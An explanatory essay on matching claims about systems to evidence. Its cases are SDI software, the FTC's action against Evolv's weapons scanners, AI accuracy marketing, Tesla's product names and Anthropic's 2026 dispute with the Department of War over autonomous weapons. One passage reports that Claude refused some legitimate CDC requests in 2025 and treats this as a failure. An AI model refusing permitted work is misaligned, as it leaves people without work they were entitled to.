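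Parnas's record in military software refutes the charge of incompetence, and McCarthy had little evidence for his own position. In a later draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he accused the critics of wishful thinking and argued that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware. He then listed data that would help settle the matter, such as the share of past system failures due to program faults, and admitted that his own impressions came from newspapers.

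The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so the disagreement between the two men was never tested. Some of Parnas's claims have held up better than others. Engineers have since proved programs much longer than 500 lines correct, but a proof still needs a specification. The burden of proof was also unequal, because someone who asks a country to rely on a shield has to show that it works, while a critic only has to show that the evidence is missing.

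### The Evolv case

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv Technologies. Evolv's Express scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. They use electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of objects on people who walk through. According to the complaint, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, that they were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and that they cut labour costs by 70 percent.

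In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50 percent. Citing the court filing, Gizmodo also reports that scanners missed an off-duty police officer's gun but flagged a student's lunchbox.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to find more knives. The company told users that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that users might need more staff.

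A seller of a weapons scanner could truthfully quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a less sensitive one, so a buyer needs both figures from the same setting. A claim that the scanner detects all weapons is worse, because no trial can support it. Even if the scanner detected all 300 dummy weapons in a trial, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses no more than 1 percent of similar weapons.

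The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises a second charge in the FTC's complaint. Evolv had promoted a test report as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings and sponsored lunches at their conferences. A school that asked for outside evidence could have received this report.

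Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement that NBC Chicago quoted, the company said the inquiry was about how it had described the technology in past marketing.

A court entered the order against Evolv on 5 December 2024. The text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results. Evolv must already have competent and reliable evidence when it makes a claim about any of these. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods accepted in their profession. The ban also covers implied claims, including those made through a product's name.

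Some schools also gained the right to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excludes schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, and those that had bought 15 or more. Presumably the FTC thought these customers were better able to judge the scanners for themselves.

All five commissioners voted to file the case, but they disagreed about letting customers cancel their contracts. Under the law the FTC used, a court can order a company to stop doing something but not to repay money. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak thought the cancellation provision went too far because it rewrote existing contracts. Ferguson supported it, though he thought it was at the very edge of the agency's authority. He reasoned that Evolv was still enforcing contracts it had won by misrepresentation, and that the order only stopped it from doing so in future.

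The remedy came two years after the stabbing and did not refund what the schools had already spent. A buyer is better off writing the promised miss and false-alarm rates into the contract, with a right to cancel if a local trial contradicts them.

### Accuracy figures and product names

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patient records, and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. It settled with the Texas attorney general over this claim in September 2024 and denied wrongdoing. By the zero-failure rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support such a claim.

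In April 2025, US regulators acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. They alleged that it was 53 percent accurate on general text because its developers had trained it on academic writing. A figure near 98 percent might have been fair for student essays, but Workado had also sold the detector for checking other kinds of text.

A product's name can imply a capability even when no performance figure is given. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both systems need a driver who is watching the road. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, and dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

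Tesla maintained that it had always told drivers to pay attention. But drivers see the system's name every day and may read the manual only once, if at all. Even those who know the warning have to keep watching a system that rarely fails, which people do badly.

### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

In 2026 Anthropic got into trouble for saying that its Claude models were not good enough. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts with his department (formerly the Department of Defense) allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

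Anthropic's chief executive refused to let the company's models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this use. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic based its limit on weapons on reliability and its limit on surveillance on fundamental rights.

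The government's main argument was about control. Hegseth said the department must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. He designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of the department's sensitive systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a milder case for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

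Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The judge also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were very close to a deal.

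In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, on the majority's reading, this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on use.

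On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

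Neither court decided whether Claude could select targets reliably. The dispute mixes questions that need different kinds of answer:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How often would the model attack the wrong target? | Tests in stated conditions, including against an enemy who adapts |
| How often is tolerable? | The laws of war, and the judgment of people who answer for the result |
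| Who has the final say on use? | Contracts, legislation and the courts |

A model's reliability is a separate question from who has the right to decide how it is used. Anthropic could be right about the error rate without having any claim to a veto. Even with the right to decide, the department could still field a weapon that kills the wrong people, because a contract that permits any lawful use does not make the model fit for every lawful use.

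Amodei's warning deserves some weight because it ran against his company's commercial interest. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. But a reputation for caution is also worth money, and his statement gives no test, error rate or tolerable limit. These omissions matter less in a warning than in a sales claim because whoever wants to field the weapon should have to show that it works, as with the missile shield. But they leave outsiders unable to tell when the warning has stopped being true. Amodei was writing about the systems of February 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

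A supplier that loses the argument over control can still tell the customer in writing what it has and hasn't tested, so that the customer at least knows the evidence when deciding. Some suppliers will want to go further and refuse to sell, as Amodei did. Parnas similarly refused to stay on the panel.

### Writing a claim the evidence supports

Suppose a company tests a weapons scanner on 1,000 volunteers, gets 990 right and advertises it as "99% accurate". The figure is sound, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 98.2 to 99.5 percent, but it gives a buyer very little information. If 20 of the volunteers carried dummy weapons, a scanner that never raised an alarm would still score 98 percent, because it would be right about the other 980. The advertised scanner's ten errors could all be false alarms, or they could all be missed weapons, in which case it missed half the weapons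 in the test.

Suppose the scanner in fact missed 2 of the 20 weapons and raised 8 false alarms. The company could defend a claim with these parts:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag people carrying a handgun, or a knife with a blade over three inches |
| Conditions | Indoors, adults walking in single file, with bags and coats |
| Model version | Version 4.2 at sensitivity setting C |
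| Metric | Share of weapons found, and share of unarmed people flagged |
| Sample | 1,000 volunteers, 20 of them with dummy weapons |
| Result and bound | Found 18 of 20 weapons (90%, interval 68 to 99%). Flagged 8 of 980 unarmed people (0.8%, interval 0.4 to 1.6%) |
| Attacker assumed | Ordinary concealment in clothes or bags. Nobody studied the scanner in order to defeat it |
| Behaviour on failure | After a sensor fault, the gate closes and staff search by hand. A missed weapon gives no signal |
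| Date | Tested 9 to 13 November 2026. Not valid for later versions or other settings |

An advertisement can use a shorter version: "In November 2026, version 4.2 found 18 of 20 hidden weapons and wrongly flagged 8 of 980 unarmed adults. We did not test it against people trying to defeat it." Readers can see from the counts that the trial used too few weapons. To claim that the scanner finds at least 95 percent of weapons, the company would need a new trial with about 60 weapons and no misses.

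A claim about a model should specify the version, because products that share a name can behave differently. According to the California court's order, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than one tailored for government. Those refusals were failures for the agency, so a claim about a language model should also include how often it declines legitimate work.

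Some common phrases sound like claims but commit the seller to almost nothing. "Designed to detect knives" describes an intention, "can detect knives" is true after one success, and "up to 99 percent" gives only a maximum. The seller can avoid such phrases by having the engineer who ran the trial approve every published figure, and by withdrawing the figure when the version changes.

The company should also list the groups it left out of the trial, such as children, wheelchair users and people with metal implants. It should list them separately from any group on which the scanner did badly. If the company left out children, a school could run its own trial with them, but it should not buy a scanner that has already failed on them.

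### Understatement

A company that fears lawsuits may prefer to promise nothing and warn only that its system "may make mistakes." That warning is true of every product, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between a scanner that misses one weapon in 100 and one that misses 30 in 100.

Understating what a model can do also causes harm. A hospital that believes no model can read head scans will not try one that might find bleeding its doctors miss. A security team that thinks models can't write convincing attacks will prepare for a weaker attacker than the one it faces.

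Statements about what AI cannot do also go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. "AI agents can't do freelance work" was a fair summary of the first result, but it was badly out of date 13 months later.

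In the later result, the agent still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, so the result does not justify leaving a project to it unchecked. The result also applies to only one model. Anthropic's own table lists about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer who read only that "AI" scored 41 percent could easily choose a model that scored about half that.

A statement that gives the test and its date remains true as models improve. For example, the best agent tested in October 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the index's projects to a professional standard, and a reader in 2027 will know to look for a newer figure. Statements about limits that come from the data, such as the inability to infer criminality from a face, don't need a date.

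The same practice helps a team that rejects a model. If the hospital rejects an appointment agent in December 2026 because the agent mishandled 5 percent of 1,000 test requests, the hospital should record the version and the result and keep the requests private. It can then test the next model on the same requests in an afternoon.
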